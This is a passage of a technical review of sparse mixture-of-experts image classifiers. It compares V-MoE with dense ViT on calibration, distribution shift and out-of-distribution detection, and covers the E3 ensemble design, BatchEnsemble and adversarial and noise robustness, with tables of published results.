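| H/14 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

V-MoE had the lower NLL at four model sizes and tied or nearly tied at L/32 and H/14. Its error rate was lower at every size, but the gap shrank from 2.3 percentage points at S/32 to 0.2 at H/14.

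V-MoE's advantage under distribution shift shrank in the same way. Allingham and colleagues tested the models on corrupted images, on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older classifier had got wrong. At S/32, B/32, B/16 and L/16, V-MoE had a lower NLL than ViT on all three. At L/32 it was ahead only on corrupted images, and at H/14 it was behind on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. The H/14 error rates on ImageNet-A were 50.2% for V-MoE and 47.0% for ViT.

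V-MoE thus did better under distribution shift at the model sizes where it also did clearly better on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues found the same relationship when they compared ensembles with single networks. This pattern suggests that V-MoE was more robust because it was a better predictor overall, and that routing gave it no additional robustness to unfamiliar conditions.

ViT was better calibrated than V-MoE on ordinary ImageNet images, with a lower ECE at every size, even where V-MoE had a much better NLL. Averaging two V-MoEs took twice the arithmetic and brought the ECE down to about the level of a single ViT, or below it at the two sizes that needed the most compute. On corrupted images, however, going from two to four separately pre-trained B/32 V-MoEs raised the ECE from 2.2% to 3.6%, even though it cut the error rate from 32.4% to 30.9%. Averaging more diverse models may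 have made the predictions underconfident, which would explain the increase, but the published figures do not show whether this happened.

For out-of-distribution detection, Allingham and colleagues fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 and mixed its test images with images from CIFAR-100 and from datasets of textures, scenes and house numbers. V-MoE generally separated the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones better than ViT did. At size B/32 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, the AUROC was 0.972 for ViT and 0.981 for V-MoE, so the share of familiar-unfamiliar pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 2.8% to 1.9%. L/32 was again the exception, with ViT better at recognising textures and scenes as unfamiliar. Results were similar with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set.

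Allingham and colleagues suggest that V-MoE had worse ECE but better detection because ViT gets the scale of its uncertainty right more often, while V-MoE is better at ranking inputs by uncertainty. If so, temperature scaling could correct V-MoE's weakness but not ViT's. Their ECE figures are for unscaled probabilities, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain after scaling. Part of the gap might also disappear under distribution shift without any correction, since V-MoE had the lower ECE on ImageNet-A at B/32, B/16 and L/16.

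### Treating experts as ensemble members

An ensemble makes M predictions for each input. A sparse model makes only one, but summing its experts' outputs may hide an ensemble inside it. Allingham and colleagues tested this on V-MoE-B/32 by changing only the last sparse layer. They passed each of the K experts' weighted outputs to the classifier separately, instead of summing them first, and averaged the K resulting predictions.

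| K | Error (%): normal V-MoE | Error (%): separate predictions | NLL: normal V-MoE | NLL: separate predictions | ECE (%): normal V-MoE | ECE (%): separate predictions | Diversity of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.76 | 17.16 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 16.70 | 17.39 | 0.636 | 0.645 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 16.72 | 17.50 | 0.635 | 0.650 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.005 |

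With two experts, the ECE fell from 3.3% to 2.4%, but the error rate rose by 0.4 points and the NLL barely changed. The diversity was 0.032, less than half that of two V-MoEs fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Using more experts made the error, the NLL and the diversity worse.

Normal training does not require each expert to be a good predictor on its own, because the loss depends on the experts' combined output. If the layer computes $g_1E_1+g_2E_2$, adding a vector $v/g_1$ to $E_1$ and subtracting $v/g_2$ from $E_2$ changes neither the sum nor the loss. Each expert is also used in other combinations, which limits this freedom but does not make the loss depend on how well an expert predicts alone.

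Suppose that in a two-class problem one expert raises the correct class's logit by 3 relative to the other class, and a second expert lowers it by 1. Adding their outputs gives a difference of 2, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.88. If each expert instead makes its own prediction, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, which average to 0.61. The second expert's output may be a useful correction to the first, but it is wrong as a separate prediction.

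This cannot be the whole explanation, because Allingham and colleagues fine-tuned the modified model with a separate loss for each prediction, and diversity stayed low even though each expert could learn to predict on its own. One likely reason is that the predictions shared every earlier layer and differed only in one expert's contribution at the end. Diversity may have fallen as K grew because a low-ranked expert's mixing weight is close to zero, so its output hardly changes the representation that all the predictions share. The members of a true ensemble have no such shared representation, and even those with shared pre-training can change all their weights independently during fine-tuning.

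### Newer vision and language models

V-MoE is an old design. *MoE-ViE* (2026), which presents a sparse encoder for images and video, says that earlier sparse vision encoders had not matched the best dense ones. The results above may not hold for newer vision models, which often learn from image-text pairs instead of class labels.

Sparse designs are much more common in language models than in vision models, but a search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study comparing the calibration of sparse and dense language models that use equal compute. The closest studies compare general performance. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) gave sparse and dense models the same total number of weights, training compute and data. A sparse model uses fewer of its weights on each token, so it can process more tokens with the same compute, and the experiments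 reused training data to supply the extra tokens. Well-designed sparse models performed better on both the training objective and later tasks.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) instead matched sparse and dense models on computation per token. The sparse models had slightly lower perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per token), at 304.5 against 306.0 in one comparison and 298.9 against 302.2 in another. These differences are only 0.005 and 0.011 in NLL, and the dense models were too narrow for practical use. Lower perplexity also doesn't imply better calibration. On ImageNet, V-MoE had a lower NLL than ViT at most sizes but was still worse calibrated.

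## An ensemble built inside a sparse model

When Allingham and colleagues let each expert in V-MoE's last sparse layer make its own prediction, the predictions were too similar for averaging to help much. Their design, the efficient ensemble of experts (E3), instead divides the experts into groups, and each group contributes to its own complete prediction. E3 stores no more weights than an ordinary V-MoE, and Allingham and colleagues report that it matches an ensemble of V-MoEs while using 30% to 45% fewer FLOPs.

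### How E3 produces several predictions

E3 changes V-MoE in two places. In every sparse layer, it splits the experts into M groups of equal size and gives each group its own router. Just before the first sparse layer, it makes M copies of each image patch's vector. From then on, copy $m$ uses only the experts in group $G_m$, so a sparse layer computes

$$y(h_m)=\sum_{e\in G_m} g_e(h_m)\,E_e(h_m),\qquad g(h_m)=\text{top}_K\bigl(\text{softmax}(W_m h_m+\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

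where $W_m$ is the router matrix of group $m$ and $\varepsilon$ is the same kind of random noise as in V-MoE. The classifier at the end turns each copy into a set of class probabilities, and E3 averages the M sets.

Suppose each sparse layer has six experts, with M=2 and K=2. Experts 1, 2 and 3 form group A, and experts 4, 5 and 6 form group B. A photograph passes through the early layers once. At the first sparse layer, the vector $h$ for one of its patches is duplicated into copies A and B. Router A might give its three experts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so copy A becomes $0.6E_1(h)+0.3E_2(h)$. Router B might give its experts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so copy B becomes $0.5E_5(h)+0.3E_6(h)$. The copies, now different, pass through the next ordinary block with the same weights, but each copy of a patch exchanges information only with patches in the same copy of the image. At the next sparse layer,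 copy A again uses only group A's experts and copy B only group B's. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 from copy A and 0.4 from copy B, E3 averages them to 0.6.

Allingham and colleagues trained the ensemble by minimising the average of its members' losses. This pushes each member to predict well on its own, unlike the experts in an ordinary sparse model.

E3 can start from an ordinary pre-trained V-MoE. The router matrix has one row per expert, so splitting it by rows gives the separate routers without adding weights. The choice of which experts to group together seems not to matter. Shuffling the 32 experts before grouping them changed the NLL on ImageNet from 0.622 to 0.620 with K=1, and from 0.612 to 0.608 with K=2.

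Most of the saving comes from copying late, since E3 runs everything before the first sparse layer only once. For the L/16 model with K=M=2, copying at the first sparse layer instead of at the input saves about 47% of the FLOPs. The extra copies take up memory, but for a large model with two groups they add only 12.5% to the memory used for intermediate values.

At size B/32, E3 with K=1 and M=2 takes 105.9 GFLOPs (billions of FLOPs). A V-MoE with K=2, which also uses two experts per patch in each sparse layer, takes 94.9, and an ensemble of two V-MoEs with K=1 takes 164.7. These figures are for fine-tuning, but the proportions should be similar when the models are in use.

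### Why E3 needs both copies and groups

Allingham and colleagues tested each change alone on B/32 models with 32 experts to find out which one matters. Every model used four experts per patch or per pair of copies, so the ordinary V-MoE had K=4 and E3 had K=M=2. E3 took 131.1 GFLOPs and V-MoE 120.1.

| Model | NLL | Error (%) | ECE (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE | 0.636 | 16.70 | 3.4 | – |
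| E3 | 0.612 | 16.49 | 1.3 | 0.198 |
| Copies without groups | 0.637 | 16.74 | 2.8 | 0.000 |
| Copies without groups, four times the router noise | 0.638 | 16.74 | 3.3 | 0.002 |
| Groups without copies | 0.640 | 16.72 | 3.4 | – |

Copying alone fails because both copies go through the same router and experts. Their outputs differ only when the router's random noise changes which experts are chosen, and even four times as much noise produced almost no diversity. Grouping alone only forces each patch to use two experts from each half. The layer then adds all four outputs together, so the model still makes a single prediction and has nothing to average.

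E3 improved the ECE far more than the error rate. Temperature scaling might have given V-MoE some of the same improvement with almost no extra computation, but the published comparison doesn't include it. ECE alone can also be misleading here. Leaving dropout on in V-MoE's experts and averaging two passes gave an ECE of 1.9%, close to the 1.8% of E3 with K=1, but a worse NLL (0.648 against 0.622).

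The researchers then let the two groups share some experts. With eight shared experts, for example, each group has 12 of its own and 20 in all.

| Shared experts | Experts available to each group | NLL | ECE (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (E3) | 16 | 0.612 | 1.3 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.617 | 1.6 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.622 | 1.7 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.627 | 2.1 | 0.122 |
| 16 | 24 | 0.639 | 3.0 | 0.077 |
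| 32 | 32 | 0.637 | 2.8 | 0.000 |

The averaged prediction got steadily worse as the number of shared experts rose to 16, even though sharing gives each group more experts to choose from. At 16, the ensemble had lost its whole advantage over V-MoE, although its members still disagreed to some extent.

Four groups of eight experts with K=2 gave an NLL of 0.620, worse than with two groups, and raised compute from 131.1 to 203.3 GFLOPs. Each member has fewer experts, and Allingham and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have to duplicate some common specialisations in every group. The model they started from may also have been a poor match, since they had pre-trained it with K=2 and all 32 experts together.

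### Where E3 matches an ensemble

The table below compares E3 (K=1, M=2) with an ensemble of two V-MoEs (K=1) that share pre-training. Both use two experts per patch in each sparse layer.

| Size | NLL: E3 | NLL: two V-MoEs | ECE (%): E3 | ECE (%): two V-MoEs | FLOPs saved by E3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 0.818 | 0.807 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 29 |
| B/32 | 0.622 | 0.620 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 36 |
| B/16 | 0.519 | 0.519 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 36 |
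| L/32 | 0.535 | 0.533 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 43 |
| L/16 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 43 |
| H/14 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 34 |

The claim that E3 matches an ensemble holds up well on ordinary ImageNet images, except at the smallest model size. But it applies only to ensembles whose members share pre-training. Two separately pre-trained B/32 V-MoEs reached an NLL of 0.588, much better than E3's 0.622.

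E3 matches the ensemble less closely under distribution shift. At every size except H/14, the ensemble had a lower NLL than E3 on corrupted images, on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet-A. Compared with a single V-MoE with K=2, E3's NLL averaged over the three shifted test sets was 1.2% worse at S/32, less than 1% better at B/32 and B/16, and 8.3% better at H/14. E3 did better on calibration than on NLL. On corrupted images at B/32, the ECE was 2.2% for E3, 3.2% for the ensemble and 5.0% for the single V-MoE.

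Out-of-distribution detection is E3's weak point. These are the AUROCs for telling CIFAR-10 images, on which the models were fine-tuned, from CIFAR-100 images:

| Size | ViT | V-MoE, K=2 | E3 | Two V-MoEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.967 |
| B/32 | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| B/16 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| L/32 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| L/16 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

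At S/32, E3 ranked 4.3% of familiar-unfamiliar pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3.3% for V-MoE, and did slightly worse even than the dense ViT. At the two large sizes it was as good as the ensemble or better. But even with L/16 models, E3 did worse than V-MoE when the models were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.954 compared with 0.968. Someone who wants an ensemble mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs would therefore have to test E3 on those inputs, because its good calibration on ImageNet does not carry over to this task.

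All these models had extensive pre-training. In a small preliminary test without pre-training, an S/32 E3 with K=1 and M=2 reached an NLL of 1.420 on ImageNet, against 1.478 for V-MoE with K=2. Allingham and colleagues tested E3 only on image classifiers and suggested text as a natural next step.

### BatchEnsemble

E3 takes the idea of copying its input from BatchEnsemble, an earlier way of fitting several members into one network, which Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba introduced in *BatchEnsemble* (2020). Its members share far more than E3's do. Each layer has one weight matrix $W$ for all members, and member $m$ adds only two vectors, $r_m$ and $s_m$. The member's weights are

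$$W_m=W\circ(r_m s_m^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying matching entries. The matrix $r_m s_m^{\top}$ has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. With $r_m=(1,2)$ and $s_m=(1,3)$, for instance, its rows are (1, 3) and (2, 6).

A layer never has to build this matrix, because

$$W_m x=r_m\circ\bigl(W(s_m\circ x)\bigr).$$

*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) explains that each member rescales the layer's inputs and then its outputs, before the activation function. This takes little extra memory. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a size found in ViT-B, the members share about 2.4 million weights and each adds 3,840 numbers.

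The saving in arithmetic is much smaller. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that the rescaling takes little compute compared with a matrix multiplication, but this is the overhead for one member. To get M predictions, BatchEnsemble must process M copies of the input, so it does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary ensemble. It can run all the copies in a single batch and stores only one set of large matrices.

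*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) describes a version of BatchEnsemble that first trains an ordinary deep ensemble and then trains each BatchEnsemble member to imitate a different member of that ensemble. This keeps the model small but saves nothing in training. In 2022, researchers at Google combined BatchEnsemble with changes to the final layer in Plex, a set of extensions meant to make large pre-trained vision and language models more reliable.

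Allingham and colleagues added BatchEnsemble to the last layers of a dense ViT-B/32, so that its members, like E3's, could share one pass through the earlier layers. Two members lowered the NLL from 0.688 to 0.682 and the ECE from 2.2% to 2.1%, for 25% more FLOPs. Four members lowered them to 0.675 and 1.7%, for 74% more. E3's NLL of 0.622 also reflects V-MoE's additional experts, so it is fairer to compare how much each method improves its own base model. Going from V-MoE with K=1 to E3 with K=1 and M=2 took 29% more FLOPs and lowered the NLL by 0.020, about three times the gain from two BatchEnsemble members. BatchEnsemble also typically needs about 50% more passes over the training data, while E3 needs no extra passes.

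### The 2026 test of BatchEnsemble

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) went further in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, arguing that the method hardly forms an ensemble. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, with five random seeds for each of four methods: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout with four forward passes, a deep ensemble of four, and a BatchEnsemble of four. They tested the models on ordinary images, images with the strongest level of corruption, and photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the ensemble's prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions.

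| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) | Disagreement | NLL, corrupted | ECE (%), corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 0.237 | 3.4 | – | 2.545 | 32.3 | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 0.210 | 2.1 | 0.022 | 2.054 | 25.1 | 0.088 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 0.152 | 0.7 | 0.037 | 1.682 | 20.6 | 0.176 | 0.924 |
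| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 0.230 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 2.357 | 30.8 | 0.008 | 0.888 |

BatchEnsemble's results were close to those of the single network throughout, and its members barely disagreed. On corrupted images, their disagreement was about a twentieth of the deep ensemble's. Even Monte Carlo dropout, which adds no weights, did better than BatchEnsemble on NLL and ECE. The AUROC figures are less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the single network extends 0.024 either way.

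BatchEnsemble also didn't save much training time. Each member was trained on every image, and training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for the single network. BatchEnsemble did have fewer weights, 11.2 million compared with the deep ensemble's 44.7 million.

Zamyatin and colleagues then examined the members of a much smaller network, trained on handwritten digits. BatchEnsemble's members almost always predicted the same class, whether the images were ordinary digits, corrupted digits or pictures of clothing. Their weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to one. The deep ensemble's members differed in both their predictions and their weights. The agreement in predictions is the stronger evidence, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. Independently trained networks would therefore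 have dissimilar weights even if they behaved alike.

The paper also argues mathematically that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small share of the weight combinations available to a deep ensemble. Dividing each entry of one member's weights $W_1$ by the matching entry of another's $W_2$ always gives a rank-one matrix, which almost never happens with two independently trained matrices. BatchEnsemble's members could still disagree, because a small share of the possible weights can contain very different functions. Flipping the signs of some entries in $r_m$ and $s_m$, for example, would change a member drastically.

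A more direct explanation is that the members share the same feature detectors and differ mostly in how much each one counts. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, multiplying a unit's summed input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So, leaving biases aside, positive factors can strengthen or weaken a unit's signal but can't make the unit respond to anything new. Zamyatin and colleagues started the factors at random values around one, which makes most of them positive. Allingham and colleagues, following the original paper's advice, also considered starting with random signs, which the 2026 test did not try.

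Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their test, which is that they did not repeat the original BatchEnsemble experiments. The original study reported better results with wider and deeper networks and 250 to 375 passes over the data. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that improvement came from the networks' capacity and not from ensembling. They also tested no Transformers, a gap that the ViT results of Allingham and colleagues partly fill. In those results, BatchEnsemble beat the single model only slightly, and its diversity was 0.040 against E3's 0.217.

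### What makes members disagree

Allingham and colleagues also scored the members of each ensemble separately, which shows how much of the final result came from averaging. All the models below are B/32 with two members, and the sparse ones use K=1.

| Ensemble | Diversity | Members' mean NLL | NLL after averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble on ViT | 0.040 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.011 |
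| Two V-MoEs, shared pre-training | 0.073 | 0.643 | 0.620 | 0.023 |
| E3 | 0.217 | 0.677 | 0.622 | 0.055 |
| Two V-MoEs, separate pre-training | 0.214 | 0.643 | 0.588 | 0.055 |

The gain from averaging rises with diversity, as expected from the mathematics of averaging. E3 gains as much from averaging as two separately pre-trained models do, but its NLL is worse because its members are weaker, each having only half of the experts.

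Allingham and colleagues attribute E3's diversity to the many weights its members do not share. The base model's dimensions imply that each of the two members has about 150 million weights of its own, all in two sparse layers, and shares about 90 million with the other. The experiment with shared experts supports this explanation, since diversity fell each time the groups had fewer experts of their own. It also shows that members can share all the early layers and still disagree.

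E3's members also differ because they start fine-tuning with different groups of experts, which pre-training has already made different from one another. Two V-MoEs fine-tuned from one pre-trained model start as near-identical copies and have little time to diverge. They were only a third as diverse as E3's members even though they share no weights, so the number of separate weights cannot fully explain the diversity.

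A variant of BatchEnsemble in the 2026 study supports the same conclusion. Zamyatin and colleagues gave each member its own rank-one factors for every three-by-three filter, or six numbers for every nine shared weights. Each member had many more numbers of its own, but they could still only rescale the shared filters. Disagreement on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.002 to 0.010, still well below the deep ensemble's 0.037, and accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.1%.

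The starting point therefore seems to matter at least as much as how many weights the members don't share, although E3's weaker members may also disagree more simply because they make more mistakes. Starting both of E3's groups from copies of the same 16 experts would help separate these explanations, because the members would have just as many weights of their own and just as few experts, but no differences left over from pre-training.

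## Sparse models under adversarial and noisy inputs

A tiny change in the input, like a rounding error, can swap two experts whose router scores are nearly tied. Suppose experts A and B tie for the last place among the K chosen, and either would receive a mixing weight of $g$. Replacing A with B then changes the layer's output by

$$g\,\bigl(E_B(h)-E_A(h)\bigr).$$

This difference stays the same however small the change in input, so the output jumps. Ordinary dense networks have no such jumps, and an attacker might be able to exploit them in a sparse model.

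*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sparse model's output can jump at inputs where experts tie for selection. Inputs with an exact tie have zero total volume, but inputs close to a tie take up some space. Nearly all of that space lies near ties between just two experts, because the share near ties of $n+1$ experts shrinks like $(\epsilon/R)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the distance that counts as close and $R$ is the radius of the region considered. An input that drifts at random will eventually cross a boundary, and with probability one it will do so at a two-expert tie. The damage depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ.

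### Adversarial robustness and the Lipschitz constant

A classifier is adversarially robust if small changes to its input, chosen deliberately to mislead it, do not make it wrong. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $z$ that raises the loss most within a size limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\|z\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\bigl(f(x+z),y\bigr).$$

For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. With a limit of 8/255, each value can change by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network, so researchers search for a harmful change in many small steps and measure accuracy on the altered images. A better search might find more errors, so the measured accuracy is an optimistic estimate. Adversarial training uses images altered this way as training data.

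The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. If the constant is 5, changing the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.05. A small constant therefore guarantees that a small change in input cannot overturn a clear decision. When the constant is large, small changes may or may not overturn such decisions, because the steepest part of the function may be far from any real input.

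In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) asked whether the extra parameters of a sparse model, which add little arithmetic, can make low sensitivity to input changes possible. They started from a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that a function with P parameters that memorises N training examples of dimension D has a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{ND/P}$. More parameters lower this bound and so allow lower sensitivity, but they do not ensure it.

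### How routing adds sensitivity

A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so their theory covers a smooth mixture instead. It runs all E experts and weights each output $f_i(x)$ by a router probability $p_i(x)$, the softmax of the scores $\langle s_i,x\rangle$, where $s_i$ is the router's learned vector for expert $i$. When the input changes, the output changes for two reasons: the experts' own outputs move, and the weights between them shift. With $L_i$ for the Lipschitz constant of expert $i$, the slope satisfies

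$$\|\nabla f(x)\|\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{E}p_i(x)L_i+\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{E}p_i(x)f_i(x)\bigl(s_i-\bar s(x)\bigr)\Bigr\|,\qquad \bar s(x)=\sum_{j}p_j(x)s_j.$$

The first sum is at most the largest of the experts' constants. The second part is the routing term. With two experts, $s_1-\bar s=p_2(s_1-s_2)$ and $s_2-\bar s=-p_1(s_1-s_2)$, so the routing term becomes

$$\bigl\|p_1p_2\,(f_1-f_2)(s_1-s_2)\bigr\|.$$

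At equal weights the routing term is $\|\tfrac14(f_1-f_2)(s_1-s_2)\|$, its highest value for given outputs and router vectors. It is zero when one expert has all the weight. For example, if the experts return 3 and −1 and the router vectors are a distance of 2 apart, the term is 2 at equal weights but only 0.08 when one expert has 99% of the weight. If the experts return 3 and 2.8 instead, the term is only 0.1 even at equal weights. Routing therefore adds much sensitivity only where both experts have substantial weight and their outputs differ widely. The jump in a sparse layer depends on the same difference between outputs.

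### When experts are less sensitive than a dense model

The rest of the bound depends on how sensitive the experts are. To compare their sensitivity with a dense model's, Puigcerver and colleagues analysed linear models with fixed routing, in which each example is assigned to one expert in advance and stays with it however the input changes. The Lipschitz constant of a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$ is the length of $w$.

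A dense linear model fits the training examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a target of 1, using the weight vector $w=(1,1)$, which has length 1.41. Two experts trained on one example each learn the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), both of length 1. The dense model is more sensitive because changing the second coordinate of the first example also changes its output, but not the first expert's. In general, if the data fall into E groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces and the experts' weight vectors are equally long, each expert's Lipschitz constant is $1/\sqrt E$ times the dense model's. With 32 experts, it is about 5.7 times smaller.

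The result reverses if the two groups lie in opposite directions but have the same targets. With examples 1 and −1 and a target of 1 for both, the experts learn weights of 1 and −1, while the best dense weight is 0. The dense model then has the lowest possible sensitivity because it returns 0 for every input, but it fits neither example.

Between these extremes, the guarantee weakens as the groups overlap, and it can disappear. Puigcerver and colleagues note that V-MoE's routing clusters features to some extent, but its training doesn't explicitly encourage the router to separate the data as the theorem requires.

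### Noise in the features

Ignoring irrelevant coordinates also helps against random noise. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) analysed this in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, using a linear model whose features fall into blocks. Each input has a signal in only one block, but noise affects every block. The experts together have as many weights as the dense model, and a nearly perfect router sends each input to the expert for its block.

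Suppose there are four equally common blocks of one feature each, with a signal variance of 8, a noise variance of 1 and a true weight of 1. The best expert has a weight of 8/9 and a mean squared error of 0.89. The best dense model has to use the same four weights for every input. Each is 2/3, which limits the noise. Its error is 2.67, half of which comes from noise in the three irrelevant features. If the noise variance doubles after training, the errors rise to 1.68 for the expert and 4.44 for the dense model.

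This advantage depends on correct routing. If an input also contains a signal from another block at twice the usual strength, the router may send it to the wrong expert. In the same example, the expert's error then rises to about 34 and the dense model's to about 17, because the dense model still makes some use of the right feature. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that specialised experts can do harm when routing fails.

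The researchers tested the idea on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal values of a frozen language model, T5-small. Some probes were ordinary linear classifiers with different kinds of regularisation, and others used a router to choose among several linear experts. The table shows how much performance fell, in per cent, when they added strong Gaussian noise to those values.

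| Task | Best ordinary probe | Routed probe |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 10.55 | 8.60 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 10.25 | 7.67 |
| MNLI (inference) | 9.31 | 7.98 |
| AG News (topic) | 3.92 | 7.75 |

The routed probe lost less on three tasks but nearly twice as much on AG News. In another comparison at the same noise level, reported in the paper's appendix, routed probes lost 26 to 27 points on AG News and an ordinary probe lost 32, so it is uncertain which kind of probe loses more on that task.

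Real features do not fall into perfectly separate blocks, so Sun and colleagues also tested artificial data in which the blocks overlap. The experts kept an accuracy advantage of 9 to 10 points, from 70.3% against 60.6% with no overlap to 65.7% against 56.6% with the most. However, every input in this test went to the correct expert, so the results do not cover the most important failure, which is sending an input to the wrong one.

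Sun and colleagues' largest test compared V-MoE-B/16 with the dense ViT-L/16 on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise. V-MoE's accuracy fell from 84.8% on clean images to 59.7% under the strongest noise, while ViT's fell from 84.3% to 46.6%. The 13-point gap under noise is hard to attribute to routing, because the models had different training recipes and V-MoE used images 384 pixels wide, while ViT used images 224 pixels wide. Sun and colleagues stress that V-MoE used only 37% as many weights per patch, but it processed 576 patches per image to ViT's 196, so the two models did about the same amount of arithmetic per image.

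### Attacks on V-MoE

Puigcerver and colleagues attacked models that were much closer in design. They replaced every second feed-forward layer of the dense ViT-B/32 with a sparse layer that uses two of 32 experts. They also trained a larger dense model and sparse models with fewer experts. All were pre-trained on JFT-300M and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The figures below are for clean images.

| Model | Stored weights (millions) | GFLOPs per image | ImageNet error (%) |
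|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 102 | 8.9 | 19.3 |
| Larger ViT | 194 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| V-MoE, 2 experts | 131 | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| V-MoE, 4 experts | 187 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| V-MoE, 32 experts | 981 | 12.4 | 17.8 |

They then attacked the models with a 40-step search, using a range of limits on how much each pixel value could change. V-MoE had a lower error than ViT-B/32 over a wide range of limits, and only the larger ViT roughly matched it. On JFT-300M, an attack with a limit of 0.001 raised the error of ViT-B/32 from 60.7% on clean images to 74.4%. A 100-step search raised it to 75.7% and did not change the ranking of the models.

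Adversarial fine-tuning with a limit of 8/255 made both models more resistant to larger attacks, and V-MoE again did better over a wide range of attack sizes. But the fine-tuning also raised the error on clean images to 51.7% for ViT and 49.8% for V-MoE.

Puigcerver and colleagues say V-MoE and ViT-B/32 use the same amount of compute, but V-MoE needs 39% more arithmetic per image. The two-expert V-MoE is a closer match to the 32-expert model, since it applies both experts to every patch without selecting between them and needs almost as much arithmetic. On JFT-300M, robustness improved as the number of experts rose to 16. On ImageNet, all the models with more than two experts had about the same accuracy under attack, even though their clean error continued to fall, so most of the extra weights added no robustness there. Models with lower clean error were generally more robust, much as V-MoE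 did better under natural distribution shift where it was the better classifier. The researchers reported no repeated runs, but said that accuracy under attack was fairly stable across settings.

The attacks often changed which experts the router chose for a patch. Puigcerver and colleagues measured the rate of change as one minus the average overlap, where a patch's overlap is the number of experts chosen both before and after the attack divided by the number of distinct experts chosen across both times. If one of a patch's two experts changes, the two selections have one expert in common out of three, so the change is 2/3. In an early layer, the rate reached about 0.2 with the standard search and 0.5 with the stronger one, equivalent to one expert changing for 30% and 75% of the patches. V-MoE still kept its advantage over ViT-B/32.

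Expert capacity is another possible weakness, because an attacker might try to send so many patches to the same experts that the layer has to drop some patches. The researchers tested this by making the attack's search also maximise the training penalties for uneven load, but this gave the attack no significant advantage.

The researchers infer that experts with nearly equal router scores give similar outputs, so swapping one for another does little harm. This is a hypothesis, because they did not compare the experts' outputs directly. The experts must still differ on some inputs, because otherwise V-MoE would be no more accurate than a dense model. A small mixing weight on the swapped expert would also limit the harm.

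### Adversarial training in convolutional networks

Routing has caused more trouble in convolutional networks. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built sparse versions of ResNet-18 and other networks in which each expert is a subset of a layer's channels. They compared each sparse network with a dense one about as large as the part of the sparse network that processes a single image. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy under attack after adversarial training, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 on ImageNet.

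| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | 48.1 | 26.4 | 41.2 |
| Sparse network, usual training | 45.6 | 22.7 | 35.6 |
| Sparse network, alternating training | 51.8 | 28.1 | 43.3 |
| Full dense network | 50.1 | 27.2 | 44.6 |

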